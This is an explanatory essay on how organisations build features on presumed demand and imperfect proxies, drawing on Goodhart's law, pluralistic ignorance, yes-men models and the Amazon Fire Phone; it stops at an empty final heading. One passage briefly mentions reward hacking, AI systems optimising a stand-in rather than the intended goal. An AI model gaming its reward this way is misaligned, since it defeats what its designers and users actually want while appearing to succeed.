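# How organisations come to build what others are presumed to want, and the parallel with proxy objectives in machine learning

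## Goals, proxies and presumed demand

Organisations often spend money and months of work on features that no customer has requested. The people who approve such a feature may have no use for it themselves, but they expect that customers, a superior, investors or the customers of a rival that already offers it will want it. Economists, sociologists and accounting researchers have each described parts of this practice, usually as a problem of managing by measures or of misjudging other people. Computer scientists meet a related problem when they train an AI system on an imperfect stand-in for what they want and the system becomes good at the stand-in.

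A hypothetical company sells invoicing software to 4,000 small businesses, mostly plumbers, translators and the like. The executives are deciding whether to add a chat assistant that could answer questions such as "who still owes me money?" No customer has asked for one. Of last quarter's 1,200 support messages, the largest group asked for better payment reminders. The product managers, who draw up the list of features to build, think the executives want an assistant, because the chief executive has twice brought up AI at staff meetings. The executives think the investors want one. The investors have seen assistants in other software and assume that customers want them.

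A *goal* is the result an organisation or designer wants. In this company, the goal is for customers to get their invoices paid sooner. A *proxy* is anything observed or believed that people use in place of the goal when making decisions. The number of customers who open the assistant each week, a survey answer and the chief executive's approval would all be proxies. *Presumed demand* is the belief that other people want something, held without evidence from their behaviour. All three groups in the company hold such a belief. It could still be true, since the term refers only to the basis for the belief. If customers were already pasting their invoice lists into a general-purpose chatbot to ask questions about them, the company would have evidence from behaviour and the demand would no longer be presumed.

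### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Goodhart's law, the best-known statement about proxies, began as a remark on British monetary policy. In 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, estimated a demand-for-money function, an equation that predicts how much money people and firms hold from their incomes and from interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, because interest rates alone could keep money under control if the equation held. Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the equation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, broke down within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart puts much of the blame on the change of regime, which made banks compete so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money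 they had borrowed. Similar equations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. In its usual form, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, the law is that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control the thing it describes.

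Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, made a similar claim about social statistics, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that he arguably made it first. Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. His claim goes further than Goodhart's because it covers damage to the activity as well as to the indicator. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that Campbell was concerned with participants who exploit a metric, and Goodhart with an inference that stops working when the rules change. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) reworked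 this into the version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper, *'Improving ratings'*, was about the spread of audit in British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, because the more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular student.

The three statements overlap but differ, and Manheim and Garrabrant suspect that wide use has made the term "Goodhart's law" ambiguous. Here it means that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once it is used to steer people or systems.

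### Regulator, goal, agent, proxy

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) try to bring these laws and about a dozen related ones into a single framework. Their examples include school tests, company performance indicators, addiction and peacock plumage. In each, they identify a *regulator* that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy. Optimising the proxy then tends to make it diverge from the goal, which they call *proxy failure*.

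The rats of the title lived in Hanoi, where in 1902 French colonial officials, afraid of plague, paid rat catchers for every corpse. Deliveries rose sharply, but the number of rats in the sewers seemed not to change. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials switched to paying one cent a tail and opened the scheme to all residents. Rats without tails then appeared in the streets, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed, and some residents began to farm rats. When the officials ended the programme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged. The table compares this case with the invoicing company, assuming that the executives have approved the assistant and now judge the team by how many customers open it.

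| Part | Meaning in John and colleagues | Hanoi | The invoicing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whatever pursues the goal by giving feedback to agents | The colonial government | The executives |
| Goal | The state the regulator seeks | Fewer rats | Customers get paid sooner |
| Agent | Whatever the feedback acts on | Residents who deliver tails | The product team |
| Proxy | An output or property of the agents that the regulator uses to approximate the goal | Tails delivered | Customers who open the assistant each week |

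John and colleagues mainly argue that using an imperfect proxy to regulate a complex system creates pressure for the proxy and the goal to diverge. This happens only if the proxy has consequences for the agents, so that something drives it upwards, and if some causal routes through the system lead to the proxy without passing through the goal.

The company meets both conditions. Some actions advance both the proxy and the goal, as when the assistant tells a plumber that an invoice is three weeks late and the plumber rings the client. Others advance only the goal, such as better automatic reminders, which get invoices paid without anybody opening a chat window. A third kind raises only the proxy. Suppose that 400 customers open the assistant in a normal week and 40 of them chase a late invoice as a result (invented figures). The team then makes the window pop up at every login, so 1,600 customers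 a week count as opening it, but still only 40 chase an invoice. The proxy has quadrupled while the goal has not advanced, and the share of openings that lead to a chased invoice has fallen from 10 per cent to 2.5. If building the pop-up took engineers away from work on reminders, customers may even wait longer for their money.

John and colleagues observe that, in practice, the actions that raise only the proxy often seem to be the easy ones. A pop-up, for example, takes an afternoon to build. They also think that in more complex systems, the best way to raise the proxy is less likely to be the best way to serve the goal. This seems plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing. They built their theory from collected cases of failure, which cannot show how often measures fail.

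This can happen without anyone in the company cheating. The team might have tried ten positions for the assistant's button in good faith, kept whichever got the most openings, and arrived at the pop-up that way. Words like "gaming" and "hacking" suggest a schemer, but John and colleagues insist that agents, in their sense, can be passive things that the regulator merely selects among, such as videos competing for clicks on a social media site or patterns of connection in the brain. An addictive drug raises the dopamine signal that the brain uses as a stand-in for value, and the brain strengthens whatever led to the drug without any part of it intending to. As further evidence that intent is unnecessary, they cite machine learning, where researchers call one form of the problem reward hacking.

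Their other caveat is that the failure is often partial. They chose the term by analogy with "market failure", which does not mean that a market has stopped working altogether. Pressure on a proxy also does not always separate it from the goal. The blogger Noah Smith, quoted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, calls the literal 1975 wording false and offers hand-washing as a counterexample. Governments saw that populations which washed their hands more had less communicable disease, so they pushed people to wash more, and the correlation survived. The scheme allows for this case, because hand-washing prevents infection directly and it is hard to do more of it without getting some of the benefit. Other proxies inflate, so that everyone's score rises and the required score rises with it, but the ranking still carries information. Pressure on the regulator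 matters too. A company whose customers can leave has a reason to notice when a popular-looking feature does nothing for them, though the effect may take a year or more to appear in the renewal figures.

### A number on a dashboard and a belief about other people

The weekly count of openings exists only after launch. The assistant was approved because of a different kind of proxy, the executives' belief about what investors expect. People use both kinds in place of the goal when making decisions, but the two fail in different ways.

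Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern were all writing about recorded measures, and their claims presuppose a measure that was informative to begin with. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, states that the law concerns real correlations that depend heavily on the institutions of the time, not spurious ones. The money equation did fit the data before the Bank relied on it. But nobody has compared the executives' belief about their investors with anything, so there may never have been a regularity to collapse, and the belief can be wrong before anyone has optimised anything. The belief also falls outside the table's definition of a proxy as something the agents produce, because the person deciding holds it and the agents have to guess at it. Proxy failure in the strict sense therefore covers only part of what can go wrong in the company, and the rest is error about other people.

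A mistaken belief about demand can then produce figures that seem to confirm it. The executives built an assistant because they presumed that someone wanted it, so they will look for signs that they were right. They will see 1,600 openings a week as one such sign, even though the count came from a pop-up. Optimisation can also affect the belief directly. Once product managers notice that proposals containing the word "AI" get approved, they will use it in more proposals, and the executives may mistake the number of these proposals for a sign of demand.

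Manheim points out that Goodhart and Campbell both assume a coherent goal that people understand, and that a committee of people who want different things may not have one. The invoicing company could easily be such a case. If the executives mainly want a good price in the next funding round, and investors pay more for software with an assistant, then the assistant serves that goal well while doing nothing for a plumber with unpaid invoices. Whether the company has drifted depends on which result it is judged by, and the worked examples use the customers' result.

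### Why no organisation can do without proxies

John and colleagues argue that aiming at the goal directly, without stand-ins, is often very difficult or impossible. They give three reasons, all of which apply to the company.

The first is legibility. Many goals cannot be observed directly. The officials in Hanoi could not count rats continuously, and even a perfect count would not have shown which resident to pay. The invoicing company has somewhat better information, since its software records when a customer marks an invoice as paid. But payment also depends on the client's cash, the season and how firmly the plumber writes. If the average time to payment fell from 31 days to 29 (invented figures), the company could not tell from that alone which team deserved the credit, or whether any did.

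Predicting the effects of an action is harder still. A perfect proxy would require a model of everything the action might lead to, including how customers will use the assistant two years from now and what the company's own staff will do once their bonuses depend on the proxy. No one has such a model, so a sensible measure chosen this year can fail next year for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

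The third reason is that the executives have to choose. The same engineers can build the assistant or improve the reminders, and ranking such options consistently (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) requires placing them on a single scale, at least implicitly. John and colleagues concede that some goals do not fit on one scale. The standard example is social choice among people with conflicting preferences. The executives still have to decide, and the scale their decision implies will leave something out.

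These limits matter most before a feature exists. Until launch, the executives cannot count openings or compare payment dates, so they can rank the assistant against better reminders only by forecasting what people will do with each. They have a stack of support messages about the reminders, but so far only three groups' guesses about one another for the assistant.

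## Mistaking what others might want for what they want

The invoicing company could ask its customers about the assistant, but the answers may make the executives more confident without informing them any better. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, an investor in very young companies, explains how this happens in *How to Get Startup Ideas* (2012). He thinks founders' most common mistake is solving problems nobody has.

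Graham's example is a social network for pet owners. A founder looking for an idea notices that millions of people have pets and that many of them spend a lot of money on them. If only 2 or 3 per cent became regular visitors, the site could have millions of users. When the founder describes it to friends with pets, none of them says they would never use it. They say that maybe they could see themselves using something like that. They don't want it now, but they can imagine that other people would. If every pet owner reacts this way, the site will have no users.

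The friends answer honestly, but the founder makes a mistake when adding up their answers. A friend who can imagine people using the site is guessing about other people, and the founder counts that guess as one more person who wants it. But those other people are pet owners too, and when the founder reaches them, they will also say that somebody else might use it. The estimate of 2 or 3 per cent sounds cautious, but nobody has measured it, and there are so many pet owners that even this small share would be a large number of users.

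Graham made this mistake himself. In 1995 he started a company to put art galleries online and spent six months on the software, although galleries did not want to be online. He found this out only when he tried to get them to pay, and he was slow to accept it because he had put so much time into the work. His evidence is his own experience and the companies he has seen, so his claim about how common the mistake is is an investor's judgement, though a small calculation can check his reasoning.

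Suppose the invoicing company surveys 200 of its 4,000 customers (all the survey's figures are invented).

| Question | Answer from 200 customers | Scaled up to 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Would a chat assistant be useful to businesses like yours? | 130 say yes | 2,600 |
| Out of every 100 customers, how many would use it each week? | The average guess is 35 | 1,400 |
| Will you use it yourself next week? | 6 say yes | 120 |

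A product manager who puts only the top row on a slide can truthfully report that 65 per cent of the 200 customers surveyed see a use for the assistant. But only 3 per cent of them expect to use it themselves, and they guessed that nearly twelve times as many of their fellow customers would. If the 200 are typical, their guess is wrong, because their fellow customers are no more likely to use it than they are.

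### When a group misreads itself

Social psychologists look for this kind of error by making the same comparison. Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a website where psychology students publish campus surveys, calls the average of people's own answers the actual norm and the average of their estimates of everyone else the perceived norm. When Reed students reported their caffeine intake in 2024, their own answers averaged 2.77 on a nine-step scale, while their estimates for the average student averaged 4.44. Each step is 50 milligrams wide, so the gap is nearly the amount of caffeine in a cup of coffee.

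*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most members of a group privately hold one view and wrongly believe that most others hold another. In *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, Miller (2023) traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport and stresses that members of such a group are confidently mistaken about the group's views, rather than unsure of them. In an early study, Allport's student Daniel Katz surveyed white members of American college fraternities. Most said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, but they believed that most other members did object. Most also voted consistently to keep minorities out.

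The best-known experiments are four studies of drinking at Princeton University, published by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller in 1993. *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999) describes them in detail. Prentice and Miller first asked students how comfortable they were with drinking habits on campus, and how comfortable the average student was. Students rated themselves as much less comfortable than the average student. The order of the questions or the vagueness of "the average student" might have produced this result, so Prentice and Miller ran a second study in which they varied the order and asked about friends instead, and they found the same gap.

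They then followed second-year students from September to December. The men's attitudes moved towards the view they had wrongly attributed to everyone else, while the women's did not. In the last study, students thought that others disliked a new ban on beer kegs more than they did, and those who felt out of step in this way were less willing to collect signatures or spend time on a protest.

Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, repeated the comparison with new students. On a scale from 1 to 11, 143 first-year students rated their own comfort at 6.98 on average and that of the average student at 7.76. This gap is much smaller than the one in the invented survey, and some of it could come from students understating their own comfort to a researcher. Kypri and MacLennan (2011), in *pluralistic ignorance is probably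 real but important questions remain*, note that most such research has used American college students, and they doubt how much it explains about drinking. For the invoicing company, the studies support the modest point that people can misjudge even a group they live in, and err in the same direction as each other.

If each of five executives doubts the assistant but believes that the other four are keen, the executives are in a state of pluralistic ignorance. They can correct the mistake by telling one another what they think. The term does not apply if they are wrong about what investors want, because they have then misjudged another group. They can correct that mistake only by finding out what the investors want.

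It also differs from the false consensus effect, the more familiar habit of assuming that others are like oneself. An executive who uses chatbots all day may assume that plumbers would like to as well. Miller points out that a group can show both errors at once. In the survey, the six customers who want the assistant might guess that 60 in 100 would use it, while the rest guess 34. Each side's guess leans towards its own preference, and both are far too high.

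### Why meetings do not correct the error

Five executives in a room may fail to discover that none of them wants the assistant. *The Abilene Paradox*, a 1974 article by the American management scholar Jerry Harvey, describes how this can happen in a group. On a very hot afternoon in Texas, Harvey's father-in-law suggested driving to Abilene for dinner. Harvey's wife said it sounded like a great idea. Harvey had misgivings but agreed, and so did his mother-in-law. They drove 106 miles there and back in a car without air conditioning and ate a bad meal, then found out that nobody had wanted to go. The father-in-law had suggested it only because he thought the others might be bored.

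Harvey concluded that organisations get into trouble by mishandling agreement as well as conflict. All four members of the family preferred to stay at home, but each mistook the others' politeness for enthusiasm and then expressed enthusiasm too. By the time they left, they all appeared to want the trip. An executive who suggests an assistant because the others seem to expect one can start the same sequence.

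Sociologists used to think that pluralistic ignorance required a large group whose members could hardly observe one another. Miller and Cathy McFarland argued that it can arise in small groups because people watch each other. In one of their experiments, which Wardwell describes, they gave participants an almost incomprehensible article and told them to come and find the experimenter if they had serious trouble understanding it. Participants predicted that 37 per cent of the others would ask for help, but nobody did. When people read the article in groups of three to eight and saw that nobody asked, they rated their own understanding as poor compared with the others'. This effect was much weaker when the experimenter had not offered help, since silence was then no evidence of understanding. Each person knew that embarrassment had stopped them from asking, but assumed the others were silent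 because they understood the article.

People who voice a doubt often do it too gently. Miller reviews evidence that people overestimate how clearly their feelings show, particularly when they want to express disapproval without offending anyone. Managers, for instance, overestimate how clear they have been when they give negative feedback, but not when they give praise. An executive who asks "is this the right quarter for it?" may think she has objected to the assistant, while her colleagues have heard a question about scheduling.

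The people who speak most may also hold unusual views. In the 1930s the psychologist Richard Schanck studied a small American community where a church leader he called Mrs Salt voiced strict views and people rarely contradicted her. Church members told Schanck in private that they did not share her views, but they believed the other members did. In a company meeting, one loud enthusiast can similarly lead each person to think the others agree.

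The problem also affects people on corporate boards whose job is to object. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, studied why companies stick with a strategy that is doing badly. As Jennifer Holloway reports in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they surveyed outside directors, who sit on a board to give an independent view, at more than 200 medium-sized public corporations. When a company performed poorly, outside directors tended to keep their doubts to themselves if nobody else on the board expressed any. Other directors then stayed silent too, and the company kept the strategy.

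This was most likely on boards whose members had few friendships with each other and differed in gender, education or working background. Many people would have expected the opposite, since writers on group decisions often blame silence on groups being too close. Benoît Monin, a psychologist at Stanford, told Holloway that he found this result the most thought-provoking, and both he and the researchers accept that close ties can encourage or discourage dissent. The study observed boards as they were, so the same features that kept a board's directors quiet might also have kept its strategy in place.

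Holloway's own example is a Denver charity whose board spent months planning an illegal needle exchange. Mary Seawell, its vice president, was uneasy about breaking the law but thought she was alone. When she finally said so, several others agreed at once. The quarrel that followed with the plan's main supporter eventually led to the charity's end, so the directors had reason to be reluctant to speak.

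A meeting can do better if someone first tells its members about the error. Schroeder and Prentice assigned groups of new students to a 20-minute discussion of either how students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking or how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, the students who had discussed the misjudgement reported 3.10 drinks a week, against 5.05 in the other group. The result only just reached statistical significance, and fewer than a third of the original 452 students answered the later questionnaire. Estimates of the average student's comfort moved closer to the truth by about the same amount in both groups, so Schroeder and Prentice think the discussion of misjudgement worked by reducing the pressure to conform rather than by correcting students' estimates. If that holds for executives, hearing that colleagues sometimes hide their doubts could help them speak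 up even before anyone knows how many others have doubts.

### What people say and what they do

Even if the company solves all these problems and each customer says what they personally want, their answers can still mislead. *Hypothetical bias* is economists' term for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) combined 28 studies that had measured both amounts in the same way. In the median of the 83 comparisons, the stated value was 1.35 times the actual payment, and in some it was many times higher.

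At the median ratio, a customer who offers $13.50 a month for the assistant would really pay about $10. A company could tolerate that error, but the ratios vary widely and it does not know where its own product would fall, so it cannot simply divide a survey answer by 1.35. The ratio also compares amounts of money, so it does not capture the many customers who would pay nothing but tick "yes" when the answer does not commit them to anything.

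Payment is better evidence, but people can regret what they buy. *Feature Fatigue* (Debora Thompson, Rebecca Hamilton and Roland Rust, 2005) reports three studies of how people choose between simple and complicated products. In one, participants compared digital players with 7, 14 or 21 features. They recognised that the model with the most features would be the hardest to use, but most of them chose it anyway. In another, participants rated players before and after trying them. They cared more about what a player could do before using it and more about ease of use afterwards, so the most complicated model lost some of its appeal.

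The participants were choosing for themselves, and they wanted the extra features less once they had to find their way through the menus. The laboratory trial was short, however, and some people might have come to value the features with practice. Thompson, Hamilton and Rust also modelled mathematically how many features a company should include. In their model, attracting the most first-time buyers takes more features than making customers most valuable over the years. An assistant could therefore help the invoicing company sign up plumbers even if the plumbers then ignore it, or if it makes the screen for chasing late invoices harder to find.

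### Builders who did not use their own product

In October 2022, Alex Heath of *The Verge* reported on internal memos about Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual-reality app in which people meet as avatars. Vishal Shah, the vice president in charge of Meta's metaverse work, wrote that company usage figures showed many of the people building the app spent little time in it. He asked how users could be expected to love a product that its makers did not. In a second memo, he planned to make managers responsible for getting their teams to use it at least once a week. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that month that the app had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, when Meta had originally aimed for 500,000 by the end of the year.

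The employees had headsets, free access and a professional interest in the product, so their staying away was a reason to doubt that outsiders would use it. But Shah complained at length in memos about bugs and poor quality, and people may avoid a badly made version of something they would otherwise enjoy. The weekly requirement also weakened the evidence, because once managers have to get their teams into the app, a rise in use no longer shows whether employees like it.

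Meta kept working on Horizon Worlds for years and brought it to phones and web browsers. In February 2026 the company said it would separate the product from its headset platform and develop it almost entirely for mobile. This fits the view that few people wanted to spend their evenings there in a headset, though slow headset sales would have had much the same effect.

### Building for people unlike oneself

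Graham advises people to work on problems they have themselves, because then at least one person certainly has the problem. Most organisations cannot follow this advice. The invoicing company's engineers are not plumbers, and people who make hearing aids or school textbooks are seldom their own customers. They have to form expectations about what other people want. Even Graham did so at Viaweb, the company that made his name. *Organic Startup Ideas*, persdre's summary of another of his essays, points out that Viaweb sold software for online shops although its founders had no direct experience of marketing.

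Some successful products would also have done badly in a survey. Graham says that most 40-year-olds in 2004 would have been horrified if asked whether they wanted to publish their lives semi-publicly on the internet, which is roughly what Facebook later offered them. Airbnb's founders at first meant only to let people rent out floor space during conferences, and did not foresee how far the idea would spread. If people can fail to imagine wanting something they will later use every day, a lack of requests for an assistant is weak evidence that they don't want one.

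This is a good objection to a rule that companies should build only what customers request, but a weaker defence of presumed demand. Facebook's first site was for a few thousand Harvard students, who wanted it a great deal, and Microsoft's first product was for a couple of thousand owners of an early home computer who otherwise had to program it in machine language. Neither founder needed to know what 40-year-olds would say, because people were already using the product. These are also famous successes, and for each there may be many unrequested products that nobody remembers. Companies that run controlled experiments on new features regularly find that many have no benefit.

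An expectation about strangers is a prediction, which a company can test by deciding beforehand what observation would count against it and then looking at what people do. No one has done either for the executives' belief that customers want an assistant. If few customers ask for it, the executives can say people don't know what they want until they see it, and if few use it after launch, they can say the market needs time.

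They could instead offer a rough version of the assistant to 50 customers for four weeks, with no pop-ups, and predict that at least 15 will still be asking it questions in the last week (invented figures). They would count users in the last week because curiosity alone will bring people in at the start. If 20 customers are still using it, the company has evidence of demand, even though none of them requested an assistant. If only four are, the prediction has failed for this group. In a stricter test, they would also ask the customers to pay.

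Choosing the 50 still takes judgement. A trial of Facebook among 40-year-olds in 2004 would have given a clearly negative but misleading result. Graham suggests that founders ask who wants the product so much now that they would use even a crude first version from an unknown company. For the assistant, these might be customers with dozens of unpaid invoices and no bookkeeper. They are not typical, so a good result among them would be weak evidence about the other customers. But if even they stop using it by the fourth week, the company has little reason to expect a translator who sends three invoices a month to keep using it.

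## Building what the boss is thought to want

A product manager who tries the assistant on 50 customers still has to report the result to a chief executive who has twice brought up AI at staff meetings. If few customers kept using it, he must decide how plainly to tell her. She has also met some customers and has her own impression of what they want. His bonus depends on whether she thinks he does good work.

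*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models why workers might agree with their superiors. Many firms have no objective record of how good a piece of advice was, so a superior has to judge it. The firm also needs to give the worker a reason to do the research. If it rewards reports that look right to the superior, the worker gains by agreeing with her. In the model, this incentive to agree comes from the firm's need to motivate effort, so it exists even if the superior dislikes flattery and wants the truth.

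### Predicting the chief executive

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how far a report can shift toward the boss's impression. The chief executive wants to know how many of the 4,000 customers would use the assistant each week. Before anyone looks into it, every number seems equally likely (a flat prior). She and the product manager each gather evidence that is right on average. With customers counted in hundreds, each person's error has a variance of 1, so a typical miss is about 100 customers. He also picks up a hint of her impression from her remarks, again with an error variance of 1. All three errors are independent. She pays him more the closer his report is to her impression, and he cares only about the pay.

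His evidence points to 200 customers, and her remarks suggest that she expects 500. To earn the most, he has to predict her impression. His evidence differs from her impression by both his error and hers, which gives a variance of 2. Her remarks differ from it only by their own error, which has a variance of 1. The best prediction weights each source by the inverse of its variance, 1/2 for his evidence and 1 for her remarks. His evidence therefore gets one third of the total weight and her remarks get two thirds, so he reports 400.

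He doesn't believe this number himself. Her hint tells him something about customers, since she has evidence of her own, but it carries the error in that evidence as well as its own. As a guide to customers, it therefore has a variance of 2, against 1 for his evidence. His best estimate of the truth puts 2/3 of the weight on his evidence and 1/3 on the hint, which comes to 300, and he added the other 100 only to match her.

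If her remarks are vaguer, with an error variance of 4, the weights in his report reverse to 2/3 on his evidence and 1/3 on the hint. The last column of the table gives the error variance that remains in her estimate after she combines his report with her own impression, assuming she knows his method and corrects for it as well as she can. Without a report, the figure would be 1.

| What he knows of her impression | Weight on his evidence | Weight on the hint | His report | Error variance left in her estimate |
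|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 200 | 0.50 |
| A vague hint (variance 4) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 300 | 0.67 |
| A clearer hint (variance 1) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 400 | 0.83 |
| Exactly what she thinks | 0 | 1 | 500 | 1.00 |

A leader who announces her view at the start hears it repeated in the reports. The repetition looks like confirmation, but she learns nothing from it. Asking more people doesn't solve this. If five product managers hear the same remarks and each gives his own evidence a weight of 1/3 and her view a weight of 2/3, findings that differ by up to 300 customers become reports that differ by at most 100. The more clearly she states her view, the more convincing their agreement will seem.

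The boss would do better to collect the reports before she says anything, although staff may then spend weeks on an idea she has already ruled out for good reasons. They will also look for hints elsewhere, such as in whom she hires or which projects she asks about.

### Effort or honesty

The boss could also stop paying for agreement, but the bonus does some good. Her impression depends partly on what customers want, so a product manager who interviews more customers can predict it better. Without the bonus, he has no reason to slant his report, but he also has no financial reason to spend three weeks on interviews. Prendergast finds that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep workers honest. The inefficiency remains even when workers do not mind risk, and it is likely to make firms more centralised. One plausible reason is that bosses learn little from reports that echo their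 own views.

The trade-off depends on what the firm can use to judge a report. *"Yes Men", Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000), a reply to Prendergast, argues that a suitable contract can still achieve the best outcome. For example, the chief executive could file the forecast and pay the bonus a year later, based on how closely the forecast matches the number of customers using the assistant. He would then do best to report his honest estimate. But a year is a long time to wait for a bonus, and if she cancels the project because of a low forecast, nobody will find out whether he was right.

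Even advisers who want nearly what their boss wants may slant their advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows how good each of several projects is and a boss who can reject them all. He shares her preferences, except that he ignores what she gains by rejecting everything. When rejecting everything is moderately attractive to her, he leans towards the project that will look better to her once he has recommended it, even if another would be better for both of them. The product manager may know that better reminders would help customers more than the assistant would, but if he expects the chief executive to find reminders dull and fund nothing, he may recommend the assistant so that his team gets to build something.

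### The Fire Phone

The staff who developed Amazon's only smartphone, the Fire Phone, worked to satisfy one superior, Jeff Bezos, the company's founder and then chief executive. The phone went on sale in July 2014. The fullest account is Austin Carr's *The Real Story Behind Jeff Bezos's Fire Phone Debacle* (2015), a *Fast Company* article. Carr interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees, most of whom were deeply involved in the project, and leaves most of them unnamed. Amazon would not make Bezos available to him.

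The project began in 2010, and Amazon had good commercial reasons for it. Apple took 30 per cent of sales made through iPhone apps, for example, so Amazon did not sell e-books in its Kindle app for the iPhone. Bezos knew people would ask why they should buy Amazon's phone instead of an iPhone, and told the team to impress customers with something big and distinctive. Staff first wrote a mock press release, which Amazon requires for every new product to keep the customer in mind.

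The phone's distinctive feature became Dynamic Perspective, which tracked the user's head with cameras and shifted the picture to look three-dimensional without glasses. It was hard to build. One team wore wigs, sunglasses and fake moustaches in front of the cameras to improve the face recognition. The eventual solution needed four cameras, one at each corner of the phone, and they drained the battery. Bezos said he wanted the feature and did not care how long it took or how much it cost.

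The engineers could think of few uses for it beyond games and showy lock screens. A former engineering head who had worked on it for years told Carr that the whole team thought it had no value for customers. Anyone who asked why they were building it was told, "Because Jeff wants it." A former designer said of the whole phone that "we were building it for Jeff". Bezos made even very small decisions, and teams began to second-guess themselves, trying to anticipate how he would react.

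Amazon scrapped most of the work before 2013 and started again. It also developed a cheap version as a backup, which some employees hoped it would launch first, but it launched the expensive phone at $199 with a two-year contract. Most reviewers found the 3-D effect worthless and distracting. Three of Carr's sources put sales at only tens of thousands before Amazon cut the price to 99 cents in September. Amazon's *2014 Annual Report* records a charge of $170 million in the third quarter for phone inventory and commitments to suppliers. That is nearly a third of the $544 million operating loss that Amazon (2014) announced for the quarter, and it excludes what the company had spent on engineers since 2010.

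Prendergast's model fits only part of this story. Designers who tried to anticipate Bezos's reactions were doing what the product manager does in the example. But nobody had to guess about the 3-D display, because Bezos had said he wanted it. Staff also argued with him. A former product lead recalled heated debate about the phone's direction, which ended with people thinking "this guy has been right so many times before". They deferred to his record or followed orders. Carr's sources spoke after the phone had failed, so they may have remembered more doubt than they had at the time.

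The phone might have failed even without the 3-D display. Interviewed by JP Mangalindan (2014) for *Amazon exec: We priced the Fire phone wrong*, David Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, blamed the price, because customers expected Amazon to undercut its rivals and it had charged the standard rate. Limp said sales improved significantly after Amazon cut the price. Victor Luckerson (2014), in *4 reasons Amazon's Fire Phone was a flop*, agrees that the phone cost too much, but adds that the lower price did not rescue it. He also points to Amazon's app store, which had about 240,000 apps against more than a million in Google's and lacked Gmail, YouTube and Google Maps. By then, smartphones made up 72 per cent of the American mobile market, so most buyers would have had to give up a phone they knew.

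Fierce Network notes that Amazon also sold the phone exclusively through AT&T. Customers of other networks would have had to switch, though none of these accounts estimates how many sales Amazon lost as a result. The effects of the price and the 3-D display are hard to separate, because some people at Amazon had argued that only distinctive hardware could justify a high price. The case therefore isn't enough to determine how much of the $170 million came from building for Bezos, but it does show that engineers can work for years on a feature without being able to say what a customer would do with it.

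Walter Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that markets correct the problem, because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. The lasting trouble, in his view, is in government. Amazon did lose money on its phone, but the charge was less than 0.2 per cent of that year's sales of $89 billion, and a large company can survive many such mistakes. Bezos at first defended the phone as a bold bet that would need many versions, but according to eWeek, some Amazon engineers later told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company was putting aside work on a new one.

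### When the boss knows more

Bezos had overruled doubters before. By Carr's account, people at Amazon thought the cellular connection in the first Kindle e-reader was an extravagance, executives worried that free shipping would hurt earnings, and critics saw the cloud-computing business as a distraction from retail. All three did very well, so his employees had no obvious reason to trust their own judgement over his.

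In the numerical example, an honest product manager also moves from 200 to 300 after hearing the chief executive's remarks, because she has evidence that he lacks. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, similarly argue that instructions carry information a subordinate cannot reasonably ignore, even when his own evidence points the other way. They also suggest that some people defy instructions to look capable, so an objection does not always indicate better information.

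But the boss already has her own impression. If a subordinate in good faith adjusts his figure from 200 to 300 after hearing her view, and she then averages the 300 with her own estimate, she counts her own evidence twice. His original 200 is more useful to her. A subordinate who has to act alone should take the boss's view into account, but one who is advising her should report what he had found before he heard her view.

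Some investors think the greater danger is a leader who steps back from the product. The venture capital firm a16z, in *Some More Things* (2021), describes founders who know the product best but follow advice to trust their people and delegate, and whose products then lose focus. This is an investor's opinion, but it fits companies whose founder understands customers better than the staff do.

Bezos's record is weaker evidence for the phone than it looks. Like Facebook, the Kindle and free shipping are famous successes, and he has said that a few of these have to pay for dozens of failures. A leader who bets this way can be right to overrule the staff even if most of the bets fail. The earlier sceptics also had different objections. They thought that the Kindle's connection and free shipping would cost too much, or that cloud computing did not belong at a retailer, whereas the phone's engineers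 could not see what the 3-D display was for. A chief executive may well know more than her engineers about what the company can afford. If they can't think of a use for a feature, she can answer by naming one and trying it on customers.

### Launches and promotions

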